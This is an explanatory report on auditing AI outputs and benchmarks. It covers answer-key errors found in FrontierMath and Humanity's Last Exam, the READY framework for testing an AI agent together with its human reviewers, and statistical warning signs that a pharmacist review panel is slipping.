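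The figure for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, covers the whole benchmark. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The earlier 2% counted only errors that someone had noticed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that all scores rose after the update but that models ranked in a similar order.

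*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects. The organisers first tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions. Reviewers had three to five minutes per question and did not have to check answers that would take more than five minutes to work out. Screening the questions with AI models probably let faulty ones through, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key has an error.

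*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-audited every question. Outside experts judged the question and its answer, AI models made eight attempts each, and internal experts made the decision, accepting 668 questions as released. Two expert teams then separately proposed repairs for flawed questions, which resulted in 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, so they cannot count as errors. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops models that take such tests. On average, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark.

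| Benchmark | How the later audit chose items | Result | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that a model often failed | At least 59.4% flawed | At least 16% flawed |
| FrontierMath | The whole set | 147 of 350 corrected or removed | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The whole set | 1,143 of 2,500 revised, 689 uncertain | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

Re-auditors also make mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which a model's answer was marked wrong, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. They decided whether the fault was in the question or its answer key, the grader, or the model. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions and agreed on 71% of them, and a third review settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. The two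 students agreed about 89% of the time on whether the model was wrong. Both had seen an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made their verdicts more alike.

Errors in the answer key make good auditors look worse than they are. If 10 of the 50 seeded "faults" are actually sound, a pharmacist with a true sensitivity of 0.70 will flag about 28 or 29 of the 50 and score about 57%. When every pharmacist marks the same seeded fault as sound, the organiser should check the key before blaming them. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or key, which suggests that confident disagreement with the key is a useful sign of such errors. But rechecking only disagreements will miss any error the auditors share with the key, such as an outdated dose limit, so some of the rechecks should be random.

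### Inspections of financial auditors

Some regulators check the work of financial auditors. In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board review selected audits of listed companies to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024, they found that the auditor had gathered too little in 39% of the audits they inspected, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest audit firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%.

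Inspectors choose many of the audits because the company or its accounting looks risky, and only some at random, so these figures do not show how common poor audits are. The fall may reflect better auditing or a change in which audits were selected. A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong, because an auditor can reach the right opinion without enough evidence.

The same distinction is useful for a panel of pharmacists. An expert who rechecks a verdict can record separately whether it was right and whether the written reasons supported it. If a pharmacist's "pass" verdict is correct but nothing shows that she opened the guideline, her later verdicts may be unreliable.

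### Testing the review path before deployment

READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues developed for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use, tests the agent and its human reviewers as one system. If the agent handles some cases alone and people review the others:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of review

The organiser chooses the routing threshold on one half of the test cases, freezes it, and tests it on the other half, because a threshold can suit the first half by luck. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above the target. Anyone who changes the threshold after seeing the result needs fresh cases. When Chatrath and colleagues picked thresholds that only just met the target on the first half, 46% of them qualified on the second, compared with 95% when they used a safety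 margin of five points.

The success rate of review can be a measurement or, like the 90% in their clinical study, an assumption. The study also reports the lowest success rate at which each system would still qualify for a 76% reliability target:

| AI system | Cases sent to reviewers | Lowest review success rate that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
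| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna would fail if reviewers were right 88% of the time, while GPT-5.5 would pass even with much less accurate reviewers. Reviewer accuracy is assumed here, but an organiser could measure it by having reviewers judge 50 referred cases with known answers. If they get 45 right, their estimated accuracy is 90%, but the lower 95% confidence limit is about 80%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower limit. The first two systems would then qualify, GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail and GPT-5.6 Luna would clearly fail. The test cases must be ones that the routing rule would refer, because these may be harder than average.

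Measuring each stage separately can make the whole audit look more effective than it is. In the mixed sample described earlier, pharmacists catch 70% of the harmful answers they see, but the audit catches only 169 of the week's 1,000 harmful answers because most never reach a pharmacist. Seeds added before the filter can reveal this, since they have to pass through routing, review and the vote like any other answer.

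READY requires a new test after a material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases, but a new reliability target requires only a new calculation. A panel should likewise be retested when it gains new members or its rubric is rewritten.

### Warning signs

Between tests, routine records can show that something has changed, though rarely what.

An absence of overrides is the clearest sign. If six pharmacists share the 2,000 random reviews, each should raise about 19 flags a week. If a pharmacist raises none, her results on seeded faults will show whether she has stopped reading or only become more reluctant to flag.

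To find out whether falling review times are causing auditors to miss faults, the organiser can compare how long auditors spent on the seeded faults they caught with how long they spent on the ones they missed. If they reviewed most of the missed faults quickly, speed is probably part of the cause. If they spent equally long on both, they more likely lack the knowledge to recognise the faults they missed.

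Agreement between auditors may fall after a new kind of question is introduced or the rubric is changed in an ambiguous way. It can rise because the auditors are improving, but also because they have stopped flagging problems. The organiser can distinguish changes in the auditors from changes in the material by reusing a fixed set of cases every few months.

Seeded results need a similar check against chance. With 50 seeded faults a week and a true sensitivity of 70%, a single week at 60% could plausibly be chance, but a four-week average of 60% is unlikely to be.

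Faults found after the panel has passed an answer are another source of evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record which outputs had human review, whether AI helped the reviewer, and what defects were found later. They would report, by severity, the share of outputs that were defective and how long each defect took to find. For a medication service, a growing share of serious faults among answers that pharmacists had passed would mean the system is producing more faults or the panel is catching fewer. If the seeded results have fallen too, the organiser should draw a new random sample from everything the panel has passed since its last good test and have different auditors review it.
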